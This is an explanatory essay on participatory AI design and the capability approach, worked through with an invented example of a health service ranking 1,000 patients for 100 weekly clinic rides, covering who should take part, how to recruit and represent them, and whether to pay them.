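# Designing AI systems with affected communities, and how participation relates to expanding people's capabilities

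## What participation and capability mean in an AI project

Participatory AI means giving the people whose lives an AI system will change a say in what the system is for, how it works and how its success is judged. These people, called the affected community, may not use the system themselves. For example, a tenant may never see the software a landlord uses to score their rental application. Participatory AI grew out of participatory design, in which designers develop technology with the people who will live with it.

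One argument for participatory AI comes from the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by how much they own or how content they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the approach in lectures in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, among others, developed it further. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI project does social good when it expands what members of the affected community are able to do and be, and makes those abilities more equal. They also argue that the community itself should judge whether a project has done this. The argument depends on stricter meanings of "capability" and "participation" than the everyday ones.

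### Sen's bicycle

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) uses the example of a bicycle to work out what poverty means in a rich country. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is transportation. That characteristic gives a person who can ride the ability to move about in a way she otherwise could not, and if she likes moving about, the ability may bring her pleasure, or "utility". Sen argued that the standard of living lies in the ability. Owning a bicycle is not enough, because a disabled person may own one and be unable to ride it. Pleasure is not the right measure either, because a cheerful person who cannot get about may still be happy, and Sen saw no reason to conclude from this that he has a high standard of living.

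A functioning is something a person is or does, such as cycling to work, being well nourished or holding a job. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. A woman who owns a bicycle and knows how to ride it but takes the bus has the capability of cycling without the functioning. *Sen's Capability Approach*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two people in the same nutritional state, one of whom is fasting and the other starving. A record of their functionings would not distinguish them, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

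The word "real" matters here too. *The Capability Approach* (2011), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the capability.

Capability theorists use the term conversion factors for the conditions that affect how far a person can turn a resource, such as a bicycle, into a functioning, such as riding it. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sorts them into three kinds. Personal factors include a person's physical condition and whether she has learned to ride. Social factors include laws, norms and power relations; in some places, custom keeps women from cycling. Environmental factors include the climate and the state of the roads, among other natural and built surroundings. These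 categories are useful mainly because they show where someone could intervene. Many conversion factors can change, and a change in one alters the effect of another. For example, a person who cannot walk is nearly immobile in a town with broken roads, inaccessible buses and no available wheelchairs, but she can get around if the town fixes all three problems, even though her body has not changed.

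A person's capability set is made up of the combinations of functionings she could actually achieve. For a trip to work, it might include walking, cycling and taking the bus. Robeyns shows why the combinations matter with the example of a poor single parent in a society with little public support. The parent could feed the family by taking a job with long hours and a long commute, or stay at home and give the children the care they need, but not both. An assessor who checked each opportunity separately would count both as available and miss that the parent has to choose between them.

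### Why development means capability expansion

The title of Sen's 1989 essay, *Development as capability expansion*, sums up what this tradition means by "development". Economists had commonly measured a country's development by the growth of its national product. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen instead described it as a process of expanding the real freedoms that people enjoy. He granted that growth can matter a great deal, but as a means to that end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses United Nations figures for 2010 to show why the distinction matters in practice. Income per head was $4,002 in the Philippines and $9,812 in South Africa. Yet life expectancy was 72.3 years in the Philippines and 52 in South Africa, and adults in the Philippines had also spent slightly longer at school. Much of the difference in life expectancy is explained by South Africa's HIV epidemic,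 which can't be inferred from the income figures.

Expanding capabilities means increasing the valuable functionings that people are really able to achieve, which is different from giving them more options. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but little else. Sen counts the eradication of malaria from a district as a gain in capability because the lives open to residents are better, even though it adds no option and they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area. Some opportunities are also bad. A husband who can beat his wife without fear of punishment has a capability in the neutral sense that Robeyns defends, but no one should want to expand it. Robeyns therefore separates describing what people can do from judging which of those things are worth promoting, and capability expansion involves both. Sen's test of value is whether people have "reason to value" a functioning,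 and he and Nussbaum disagree about whether a philosopher can draw up a list of what is valuable in advance.

In what follows, a capability always belongs to a person, and "model performance" refers to what a model can do, such as write code or pass an examination. People in AI call these things the model's "capabilities". Model performance and people's capabilities can change independently, since a better model may leave people no more able to do anything they care about. The *Human Development Report 2025*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), similarly argues that development depends less on what AI can do than on the choices people have and can realise. UNDP has published reports on human development since 1990, and in a preview of its 2026 report it still describes human development as the expansion of people's freedoms and capabilities.

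### An invented example: 100 rides for 1,000 patients

In an imaginary example, a health service has 1,000 patients who need regular appointments at one clinic, and enough money for 100 free rides there each week. It plans to build a model that ranks the patients, and the top 100 will get that week's rides. The developers want fewer missed appointments and intend to judge the model by how many are missed. So far, no patient has had any part in the plan.

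A car picks up one passenger at her door, takes her to the clinic and brings her home. Like the bicycle, this ride is a resource, and what she gains from it depends on who she is.

Suppose a man works day shifts in a warehouse, and his employer docks his pay when he is away. The clinic is open during roughly the same hours. He can already get there by bus, so the car shortens his journey but doesn't solve his actual difficulty, the lost wages. If the clinic opened one evening a week, after the buses stop, the same car would let him see a doctor and keep his full pay. The obstacle is a social conversion factor, and the clinic controls part of it.

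An ordinary car may be useless to a woman if it cannot carry her wheelchair. A van with a ramp may be worth more to her than to anyone else on the list if no bus near her home can take a wheelchair and the alternative is an accessible taxi she pays for herself. Her impairment is the same in both cases, but where she can go depends on the vehicle, and may also depend on the kerb outside her house or the door of the clinic.

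The last patient is a parent with two small children and nobody else to look after them. The car will get her to the clinic on time, but it has room for only one passenger. She can keep her appointment or look after the children, but not both, which puts her in nearly the same position as the single parent in Robeyns's example. A car with two child seats, and somebody in the waiting room to watch the children while she sees the doctor, would add doing both to her capability set.

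A count of missed appointments captures almost none of this, because it measures a functioning, attendance. The count improves just as much when the warehouse worker gives up a day's pay to come, or the parent leaves the children alone for two hours, as it would if they could come without giving anything up. It also treats a patient who has thought it over and decided to stop treatment the same as one who wanted to come but had no way of getting there, though they differ as the person fasting differs from the person starving. The count is still useful, since it is cheap to collect and missed care can do serious harm. But the health service would have to ask patients whether they could have come, or what they gave up to come, because attendance records cannot show either.

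Unlike the use of a privately owned bicycle, getting a ride from the service depends on who else gets one, because rides are scarce. Robeyns credits the economist Kaushik Basu with the point that an opportunity is real only if it remains open given what other people choose. She gives the example of a family that can afford to send only one child to university, so the youngest can go only if no older sibling has gone first. Any one of the 1,000 patients might get a ride next week, but 900 of them will not. The model's ranking therefore determines both whose capabilities the service expands and whose it leaves as they are.

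### From workplace design to participatory AI

Participatory design took shape in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked together on the computer systems that employers were introducing. They did this partly because workers knew things about their jobs that system designers did not, and partly for political reasons. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) traces the field to movements for labour rights and democracy at work, whose members saw the design of technology as a matter of power and negotiation as well as engineering. The field's methods grew out of this history. Designers study the work where it happens, build prototypes in repeated rounds with the people concerned, and openly consider whose interests are represented. The design researchers Jesper Simonsen and Toni Robertson, whose definition Bondi and colleagues adopt, describe participatory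 design as a process of "mutual learning between multiple participants".

Participation has spread to AI only recently. Of the 131 participatory AI projects in Mushkani's atlas, 124 began in 2018 or later, although that partly reflects which projects left documents that a search could find. Over the same period, public bodies were adopting models to allocate services and choose targets for inspection. Participation is harder to organise in this setting. Workers about to get a new computer system already shared an employer, and often a union. The patients in the clinic example may share only a place in the same ranking, and they may not know that the ranking exists.

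"Participation" is also an attractive word, and organisations have applied it to activities that gave nobody any influence. Mushkani therefore defined it for his atlas by two conditions that he could check against documents. The initiative must develop, deploy or maintain a system that uses machine learning or related statistical inference to automate, support or structure decisions. It must also have a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners can influence decisions. Those decisions may concern how the project defines the problem, who governs the data, how developers build the model, on what terms it is deployed or who oversees it.

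The second condition excludes projects that merely use public data and projects that run user tests without letting the results affect decisions. When vetting cases, Mushkani also rejected statements of good intention and press releases with no operational detail. He distinguishes participation for AI, where people shape a system, from AI for participation, where a system helps people take part in something else. Software that translates speeches at a town meeting is AI for participation, and the atlas includes it only if people helped design or govern the software itself.

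In the clinic example, the health service might train its model on the attendance records of all 1,000 patients. The patients would then have supplied data without participating. The service might next ask twenty patients to try out the text message that announces a ride, and rewrite the message when half of them misread the pick-up time. This is worthwhile, but it is still not participation under Mushkani's definition, because the twenty patients had no influence over who gets a ride or why. The project qualifies as participatory if a panel of patients can send the ranking rule back to the developers and the service publishes the panel's terms of reference.

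A health service could meet this definition by consulting only its nurses and drivers, since they are frontline practitioners. That is a serious gap for an argument about patients' opportunities. The definition also does not specify how much influence participants must have. Mushkani presents his documentation requirements as the minimum needed to examine a claim of participation, not as a certificate of quality. A project may meet that minimum and still come close to token participation, meaning consultation that lends a project legitimacy but cannot change it. Conversely, the atlas would leave out a neighbourhood group that ran everything well but wrote nothing down.

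A full participatory project follows a rough order. The organisers first work out whom the system will affect and settle what authority those people will have. The organisers and the affected people then find out which functionings people want to be able to achieve, agree on goals, and design the data, the model and the surrounding service. Finally, they evaluate the result against the capabilities they chose at the start, and return to earlier steps where it falls short. Bondi and colleagues add that community representatives should have the power to end the project, and that the community should decide at the outset whether it wants an AI system at all. The clinic's patients, for example, might well prefer evening appointments to a ranking.

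## Why affected people may be needed to say which capabilities matter

A health service could find out that its patients prefer evening appointments by hiring a good interviewer. This would not require giving patients any influence over the project. The capability approach offers a more demanding argument:

1. An AI project does good by expanding capabilities that people have reason to value.
2. Nobody can work out which capabilities those are just from people's resources, the total utility a project produces or the satisfaction people report.
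3. The people a project affects have knowledge of what they have reason to value, or authority over it, that others lack.
4. Therefore, a project that aims to do good must let the people it affects take part in deciding which capabilities to expand.

Someone who thinks only happiness matters will reject the first premise and can ignore the rest. For everyone else, the main difficulty is the third premise. The conclusion would not follow if affected people merely know more, because the health service could ask them what they know and then decide alone.

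### Why resources, utility and satisfaction fall short

The simplest way to avoid asking patients what they value would be to give them money. The political philosopher John Rawls held that justice should concern the fair distribution of general-purpose resources such as income, because this leaves people free to pursue their own idea of a good life. Suppose the 100 weekly rides cost $20 each. If the health service shared the $2,000 equally among its 1,000 patients, each would get $2. That might pay for a bus ticket, but not for the accessible taxi that the woman who uses a wheelchair needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen replied to Rawls that equal shares leave people unequally free because of conversion factors, even if they all want the same kind of life. The service could give the woman more money, but to set the amount it would have to know what she wants to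 do and what obstacles she faces.

A different problem with utility is that it can direct resources away from the person in greater need. In his 1979 lectures, Sen compared a disabled person who is easily pleased with an able-bodied person who is very hard to please. A government trying to make them equally happy would give more to the able-bodied person. If it tried to maximise their total happiness instead, it would favour whoever gets more happiness from each extra dollar, who may not be the disabled person.

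Reported satisfaction is also a poor guide, because how people feel about their lives can differ from what they value on reflection. A patient might give the ride service five stars because the driver was kind, even though the trip cost her a day's wages.

### Four reasons to involve the people affected

These problems show that the health service needs better information, but not that patients must take part. There are at least four ways to argue that they must.

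The knowledge version is that affected people know things that others do not. The parent in the clinic example knows she has nobody to leave her children with, which no medical record would show.

According to the authority version, people's own reasoning settles what they have reason to value. Sen takes this view when he writes about who may choose capabilities. Philosophers and social scientists can offer ideas and arguments, but the decision legitimately belongs to the people concerned. Similarly, a woman's sister may correctly predict her answer to a marriage proposal but cannot give it for her.

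Taking part in decisions may also be a capability that people value for its own sake. If so, a health service that made excellent decisions without involving its patients would still deny them something worth having.

The fairness version of the argument starts from the fact that projects create winners and losers. In any week, 900 of the clinic's patients will get no ride. They have a claim to influence the rule that leaves them out, even if they have no special knowledge of transport and don't enjoy taking part in meetings.

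### How PACT applies the argument to AI

Bondi and colleagues turned the argument into a framework for AI research called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). They were responding to the vagueness of the label "AI for social good", which critics had noted could cover both police reform and predictive policing.

Bondi and colleagues argue against judging projects by aggregate utility, the sum of everyone's gains and losses. They think this approach appeals to scientifically minded people because it turns a moral decision into maximising an objective function. They compare the result to class imbalance in machine learning, where a model trained to make few errors overall may do well on a large group and badly on a small one.

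Suppose the health service replaces an accessible van with a shuttle bus. The bus is slightly more convenient for 950 patients, who gain 1 point each. The other 50 use wheelchairs and cannot board it, so they lose 10 points each. The total rises by 450. A utilitarian could reply that losing access to a doctor should count for more, and at 20 points each the total would fall by 50. The comparison with class imbalance is therefore inexact, because a simple error rate counts all mistakes equally, while a utilitarian sum gives larger losses more weight. But the sum still does not reflect that the same 50 people bear all the losses, and someone has to decide how many points a lost appointment is worth.

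Contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic show why that decision is hard. The apps could greatly benefit public health, but they threatened people's privacy. Bondi and colleagues point out that the course that produces more utility depends on which liberties people value most and which they would give up, and that some groups stood to lose more than others. They also reject the weaker standard of a net improvement on the status quo, because such an improvement may still be unfairly distributed, violate rights, or reflect preferences that people would not have in better circumstances.

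PACT instead focuses on how a project changes people's capabilities and how evenly it spreads them. An AI system can give people a resource (such as a navigation tool), help them develop a skill, or change their surroundings. For example, predictive policing may send more officers to a neighbourhood. If robberies fall as a result, residents may be freer to go out. But if the extra policing falls hardest on people whom officers already treat unfairly, those people lose freedom and the gap between residents widens. Bondi and colleagues argue that community members themselves must assess such trade-offs.

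Bondi and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "fertile functioning" from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. A functioning is fertile if securing it tends to secure others, as work and social ties often do. Reading, for example, can help someone find a job, keep in touch with people and deal with officials. They suggest that a say in an AI project can work the same way, because people who help decide which capabilities to pursue gain power they can use to obtain others. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

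One of the community's main tasks under PACT is to choose, at the start, which capabilities the project should pursue. Its members consider which functionings they want to achieve, which matter most to the most vulnerable among them, and whether any are fertile. They also compare the project's values with their own. Bondi and colleagues imagine designers who want to prevent poaching working with a community that finds elephant hunting acceptable. An early conversation might stop that project, which the researchers think is better than investing in it and ending it later.

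The community's other task is to judge the project's success, both during and after the project. Members assess whether the capabilities they chose have grown and whether the project has damaged any others. Bondi and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities are hard to measure, and they do not endorse a particular method.

PACT draws on all four versions of the third premise. Bondi and colleagues hold that affected people better understand a project's effects, and that a project can be for social good only if it responds to the community's values. They also treat participation as a source of further capabilities, and they want every group to have a say in trade-offs that may hurt it. But they would not let a majority vote alone approve a polluting factory over the objections of the people living beside it, because they hold that each individual's capabilities matter as ends. They do not leave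 the choice of that principle to the community.

### When an AI system is of meaningful benefit

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to define more exactly what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. Their model describes one person at a time, where *x* is the resources she can obtain, *c* is her personal characteristics and *s* is the conditions of her society. A way of using her resources, *f*, produces a bundle of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Her freedom is her capability set, *Q*, which contains all the bundles open to her.

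London and Heidari single out two sets of bundles in *Q* that matter more than the rest. The first, *Q\**, contains the bundles that give her at least a minimum level of every basic capability. They hold that everyone is entitled to this minimum, whatever her idea of a good life, and use Nussbaum's list to illustrate it. The second, *M*, depends on her own values. A function *v* rates each bundle separately on each of her life goals, based on her informed and considered values. One bundle beats another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, and *M* contains the bundles in *Q* that no other beats. London and Heidari use *u* for any other preferences, such as a passing desire.

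An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- If *Q\** contained at least one bundle before the interaction, it still does afterwards.
- For every bundle that was in *M*, she can still reach one that is at least as good by *v*.

To benefit someone, the system must also improve something. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it improves only *Q*, as judged by *u*. For example, a voice-controlled speaker may slightly please someone who could already play music on her phone. They call a benefit meaningful if it improves either a person's access to basic capabilities within *Q\** or the options in *M*, as judged by *v*.

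The warehouse worker from the clinic example shows the difference. Suppose he is above the minimum whatever he does and has two goals, seeing a doctor and earning his full pay, each scored 1 if he achieves it and 0 if not. Taking the bus to a daytime appointment gives him (1, 0), and going to work instead gives him (0, 1). Neither beats the other, so both are in *M*. Taking a car to the same daytime appointment also gives him (1, 0). He may prefer the car to the bus, but the benefit is weak. Taking a car to an evening appointment gives him (1, 1), which beats both of his old options, so it is a meaningful benefit.

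This result depends on *v*. If he had no use for the extra pay, the evening appointment would do little for him. A designer who guesses wrongly about someone's values may also harm that person. London and Heidari describe a person who buys a monitoring system to keep an older adult safe, although the older adult values privacy more. They call this unjustified paternalism.

However, a designer can recognise some meaningful benefits without knowing *v*. A system that enables a patient to reach urgent treatment she could not reach before raises her towards the minimum that everyone is entitled to. The designer would still need to know something about her values to be sure the system had not closed off an option she cared about more. London and Heidari suggest that their model could guide participatory methods for finding this out, but leave the methods to future empirical work. They also leave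 open whose interests should come first when a system cannot help everyone, which is the problem the clinic faces with its 100 rides.

### Can philosophers supply the list?

If philosophers could establish which capabilities matter, designers would have less need to ask anyone else. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that human dignity requires all ten and every country's constitution should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each. She keeps the list abstract so that people can work out the details locally, and regards it as open to revision.

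Sen objects to "one pre-determined canonical list" of capabilities that theorists choose without public discussion. He does not object to all lists, since he has used selections of capabilities in his own research. But he has never explained in detail how the public should choose. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) describes the worry on Nussbaum's side of the debate that a procedure without any fixed content is empty, and that a majority could use it to suppress what a minority values.

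The disagreement makes little difference for the clinic, since few patients would deny that bodily health matters. But the health service cannot learn from Nussbaum's list that lost wages, childcare and the lack of a ramp keep particular patients from seeing a doctor. A designer who accepted all ten capabilities would still have to find out what keeps people in that town from having them.

The dispute matters more when a community rejects something on the list. Suppose a village meeting, run by men, turns down software that would teach girls to read. A follower of Nussbaum could object that the girls are entitled to an education, and a follower of Sen could object that they had no part in the discussion. If the girls had taken part and agreed with the men, only Nussbaum's follower would have an immediate reason to object.

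The philosopher Claassen (2011) defends Nussbaum's side in *Making Capability Lists*. He argues that anyone who leaves the choice to democracy first needs a theory of what makes a process democratic, and that this theory will probably include some capabilities. For example, people cannot deliberate as equals if some lack the relevant information or are in physical danger, so supporters of a democratic choice have already decided that access to information and safety matter. Claassen also denies that philosophers who make lists bypass democracy, because they can offer their lists as citizens, for others to accept or reject.

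Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, thinks contrasting philosophy with democracy makes the capability approach harder to use. In his view, Nussbaum's side overestimates how much theory is needed to select capabilities, while Sen's side could learn from the problems philosophers raise. He wants philosophers to help improve democratic processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he has identified at least 14 ways of selecting capabilities, some of which combine philosophical principles with public deliberation.

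Claassen is right that a participatory project has to start with some assumptions about what matters. But the capabilities people need for a fair discussion do not determine what they will choose. The health service could make sure that every patient can reach the meetings, understand the proposals and speak without fear, and still not know whether patients would choose rides or evening appointments.

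### Three readings of "reason to value"

The argument's conclusion also depends on what Sen means by "reason to value", which he has never made entirely clear. Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish three interpretations in *Reason to Value* (2019). The case of a patient who has thought carefully about her illness and decided to stop treatment shows how they differ.

On the procedural autonomy reading, a person has reason to value something if she has reasoned that it is valuable. The patient has concluded that more treatment is not worth having. Her conclusion settles whether she has reason to value it, and no expert can replace her reasoning. But this reading does not by itself give her a role in designing the AI system, because she could reason at home and tell an interviewer the result.

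On the process reading, people have reason to value what they would value after a proper process, which may be individual reflection or public deliberation. The patient's present view might change if she learned about a new treatment or talked to people who had lived with the same illness for years. A discussion is good evidence of where a proper process would lead if it is well run, but not if it is rushed. Participation is strictly necessary only if the process must actually take place. If it is enough to know what people would conclude, an outsider could in principle predict it.

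On the perfectionist reading, people have reason to value what is objectively valuable, whether or not they value it themselves. So health may be valuable for the patient even though she has decided against treatment. What she says can still help others work out what is good for her, but she can be wrong about it, and a whole community can be wrong about its own good.

Sen intends something between people's unexamined preferences and a philosopher's judgment of what is valuable. He accepts that people can be wrong about their own well-being, for example when they value smoking, and he wants them to examine their values through reasoning, including public reasoning. This fits the process reading best, but it leaves unclear how much of the discussion must actually take place.

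One response is to stop defining capabilities in terms of what people have reason to value. Byskov (2020), in *Beyond 'having reason to value'*, argues that a capability should simply mean a real freedom to achieve something, and that the method for choosing the relevant capabilities should vary with the purpose. Robeyns's neutral definition is similar and sensible. But a neutral definition gives no support to participation, so someone who wants affected people to choose the goals of an AI project has to argue for that separately.

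### When people have stopped wanting what they lack

Affected people may be poor judges of what they are missing. Sen observed that people in severe deprivation often make "compromises with a harsh reality" and stop wanting what they cannot expect to get. His examples include the landless labourer who barely survives and the housewife who has accepted a subordinate role. Capability theorists cite these "adaptive preferences" to criticise satisfaction surveys, but they are a problem for participation too. Suppose the woman who uses a wheelchair has had no suitable transport for years and now thinks of herself as someone who doesn't go out. She would then say no if the health service asked whether she wanted a ride.

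Sen's remedy is discussion with people in other positions. Jansson explains it with Sen's example of the sun and the moon, which look the same size from the earth. To correct that impression, an observer needs information that she cannot get by looking harder. In the same way, the woman might change her mind after meeting wheelchair users in another town who travel by bus every day. But discussion may fail. Sen admits that people do not always examine their own views closely, and panel members who have all suffered the same deprivation could confirm one another's low expectations.

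Outsiders can also be wrong about which preferences are adaptive. Jansson considers a woman who rejects education in a society that bans it for women. She may be protecting herself from disappointment or social pressure, or she may simply not want it. An observer may be unable to tell which. The economist Sabina Alkire used a participatory procedure to assess aid projects in Pakistan, and found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material well-being. A planner who assumed that poor people care most about income could have dismissed those answers as adaptation.

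Even a real adaptive preference rarely entitles a designer to decide for someone. London and Heidari describe a man who absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way and whose friend pulls him off. They think the friend is justified because he knows where the man wants to go, the man is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is a small burden compared with going the wrong way. In a design project that lasts for months, there is usually time to tell people what they don't know. Because adaptive preferences make a single survey unreliable, the health service should arrange for the woman to try an accessible van or talk to others who use one, and then ask her again.

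### Does participation assume its own idea of a good life?

Jansson raises a different objection, arguing that Sen relies on the perfectionism he rejects. Perfectionism, as she uses the term, is the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sen presents public reasoning as a way to choose capabilities without imposing an idea of the good life, but Jansson argues that he treats critical discussion as valuable before anyone has discussed whether it is. On her reading, the discussion is meant to make people more autonomous, so he must also assume in advance that the capabilities people need for autonomy are valuable. Someone who prefers to follow tradition, a religious leader or her grandmother might disagree.

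Sen could try to avoid this problem by using a purely formal idea of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous if her preferences fit together, or if she wants to have the desires she has, whatever their content. Jansson replies that this still favours people who reflect on themselves, and that it fits badly with Sen's concern about adaptive preferences. Her example is a prisoner in the film *Life of Brian* who praises the Romans for torturing him. His preferences could be consistent. To explain what is wrong with them, Sen would have to appeal to something outside his mind, such as the conditions in which he formed them, and that would be a view about what is good for people.

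Jansson seems right that Sen's approach is perfectionist, but this is a less serious problem than the word suggests. She thinks Sen could accept the charge without making his approach less appealing. Valuing people's ability to reflect and choose is a much smaller commitment than a complete account of the good life. A patient who has had the chance to form her own view can still decide to follow her grandmother's advice. But the organisers of a participatory project cannot claim to be neutral between that arrangement and one in which the grandmother decides and nobody else may speak.

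In her doctoral thesis, *The Case for a Foundational Capability of Participation*, Siddle (2025) openly makes a similar commitment. She proposes a two-tier version of the capability approach, with participation as a foundational capability. She intends this as a middle way between Sen, who specifies too little, and Nussbaum, who prescribes too much. Siddle understands participation as the capacity to engage in dialogue within social structures that let people take part on equal terms. Drawing on Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth, she argues that people develop the inner conditions for this through their relationships with others. She takes the external conditions from Nancy Fraser, who connects equal participation with social status.

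The proposal would help with Claassen's problem, because it identifies in advance what people need to choose other capabilities together. Organisers who suspect adaptive preferences could also check whether people have what they need. If the woman who uses a wheelchair expects nobody to listen to her, an invitation to a meeting does not give her the capability to participate.

Siddle proposes a capability, which people are free not to use, so the proposal allows for those who do not want to participate. A parent with two small children, for example, may prefer that the health service proceed without her. But the health service would still have to make sure that she could attend. If the meeting offered no childcare, her absence would not be evidence that she had chosen to stay away.

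### If the health service could predict every answer

To separate the versions of the argument, suppose the health service could perfectly predict what every patient would say after a full and fair discussion. It could then choose the same capabilities the patients would have chosen, without speaking to any of them.

If the knowledge version is right, such a forecast would make participation unnecessary. In practice no such forecast exists, and patients often know things that the service can't learn any other way, so participation is very good evidence. But how good it is depends on the alternatives. If careful interviews reveal as much as a panel of patients with power over the design, the knowledge version gives no reason to prefer the panel.

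The authority version gives different results under the three readings of "reason to value". If the patients' own reasoning settles what they have reason to value, they must actually do that reasoning, but the service could learn their conclusions by interviewing them. If it depends on what they would conclude after a proper process, the forecast is enough, unless that process must actually take place. If value is objective, even a perfect forecast of their opinions is only evidence of what they have reason to value. The authority version therefore makes participation necessary only if people must also decide together and their decision must bind the project. Sen's insistence on democratic procedures suggests these further requirements.

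The intrinsic-value version does make participation necessary, because a forecast gives nobody a say, but participation is still only one valuable capability among several. Patients might reasonably trade some influence over the ranking for more rides. They might also care more about having a say in how the whole clinic is run than in one piece of software.

The fairness version of the argument also holds if the forecast is accurate, and it is strongest when a system distributes something scarce. The 900 patients without a ride can accept that the service predicted their views correctly and still object that it gave them no chance to challenge the rule. They might not need to help design the model. If patients already elect the clinic's board, and the board can change the ranking rule, the service could argue that they have had a fair say. If they have no such power, they have a strong claim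 to it within the project, even if using it would not change the ranking.

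## Deciding who takes part and how much authority they have

If the health service accepts that its patients should influence the ranking rule, it first has to decide when to bring patients in, how to find them, who can speak for the others, what to pay them and whether they can stop the project. Organisers often settle these matters by default when they invite whoever is easy to reach to comment on an existing plan. These choices are hard to undo. For example, a panel that first meets after the service has bought a ranking model is unlikely to reject the model.

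### Asking before the decision to build

The health service could approach patients with a problem (people are missing appointments), a plan (a model will rank patients for rides) or a working prototype. Starting with the problem leaves the most options open. Patients could ask for evening appointments, which need no model, and the service could drop the idea of a model with almost no work wasted. The Situate AI Guidebook, by Kawakami and colleagues, is a toolkit for such early conversations about proposed public sector systems. Mushkani contrasts it with his own atlas of existing projects.

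However, people find it harder to comment on something vague. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people at commercial AI labs. One who worked with a product team said that feedback was much clearer when people had a specific product to discuss. Another recalled inviting members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect. The health service could avoid this by starting with the problem and describing several concrete responses to it, including at least one without AI. A prototype is better for finding mistakes, such as a pick-up time that nobody can read, but by the time one exists, the developers have spent money and have a reason to defend it.

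Organisers have usually consulted participants late in the process. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on participatory AI projects. Interviewees said that participants could often discuss how an organisation would deploy AI but not whether it would. The health service would make the same mistake if it signed a software contract before the first meeting, or if it put three versions of the ranking on the agenda but no alternative to ranking.

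### Finding the people affected

The service has to work out whose lives the rides could change, including people who appear in none of its data. The clinic's list of 1,000 patients is the obvious place to start, but it may omit people who gave up on the clinic years ago because they couldn't get there. They might gain more from a ride than anyone on the list. The list also omits the relatives who drive patients now.

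An open invitation costs little and avoids accusations of favouritism, but it attracts people who have free time, confidence and a way of getting to the meeting. A project about transport mostly needs participants who lack these things.

Random selection, which many advocates of public deliberation favour, gives every patient the same chance. A small random panel can still miss a small group. If 50 of the 1,000 patients use wheelchairs, the probability that a panel of 12 includes none of them is

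(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (939/989) ≈ 0.54.

The service could reserve two seats for wheelchair users, but only if it already knows that wheelchair use is relevant. It might not think to reserve one for parents without childcare.

Participatory designers more often recruit deliberately, seeking out the people a decision will affect most and those whom organisers tend to overlook. Community organisations can help, because people who ignore a letter from a clinic may answer a call from someone they know. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montréal to build a dataset of people's judgements about images of public spaces. Few projects have that much time, and this approach may still miss people who belong to no organisation.

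Delgado and colleagues also reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose most of the participants, and in 47 they relied on what they presumed about people's backgrounds. Only six projects used established relationships with a community to help decide who took part. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Another said the team had started with the people it could easily contact, and so had left out the group it most wanted to benefit. The health service could check for this by counting how many panel members have ever missed an appointment because they had no transport, and if none have, it has probably recruited the wrong people.

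### Who may speak for a group

Most of the 1,000 patients will not be on the panel, so someone has to speak for them or the panel will hear only its own members' concerns. A woman who uses a wheelchair can describe the kerb outside her house better than anyone else, but she may know little about what a blind patient needs, and it is unfair to ask her for "the disabled view". Mushkani's research in Montréal also suggests that one resident's idea of an inclusive street may be a poor guide to her neighbours'. Residents who rated pictures of streets agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity, and discussion reduced their disagreements without removing them.

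A patients' association has some advantages over an individual patient. Its members can replace its leaders, and it may have staff with time to read technical documents. But the leaders may not know what non-members want, and they may go easy on a health service that funds them. Nurses see more patients than any one patient does, but only those who manage to get to the clinic. Labs also often bring in subject specialists in place of ordinary members of the public, according to two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues. Stand-ins are unavoidable for some groups. A public sector interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that children were affected by a system but could not legally make decisions about it.

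Some projects have used software to stand in for participants. In one described by Delgado and colleagues, selected participants trained models to make allocation decisions for them, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. This seems reasonable if the participants can inspect the models, correct them and withdraw. Other researchers have used language models to generate the answers users might give. Forecasting patients' views, by this or any other method, gives nobody a say, and patients cannot question or dismiss a model that represents them without their knowledge.

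Human representatives can fail to represent people in a similar way. For example, they might make an agreement in patients' name that the patients first hear about when the health service announces it.

### Paying participants

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue that organisations should recognise participation as work by asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering to pay them. They apply this principle beyond workshops, to content moderators and to people who label images or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

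An unpaid panel is the cheapest option and may attract people who care about the subject. But the warehouse worker would lose a day's wages by attending, so he would probably stay away. Covering expenses would help the parent pay for childcare but wouldn't replace the worker's lost wages. An hourly fee would help both. Suppose the service pays 12 panel members $25 an hour for a two-hour meeting each month. That comes to $600 a month, the price of 30 rides, or about 7% of what the service spends on rides. Patients might reasonably ask whether a smaller panel would do.

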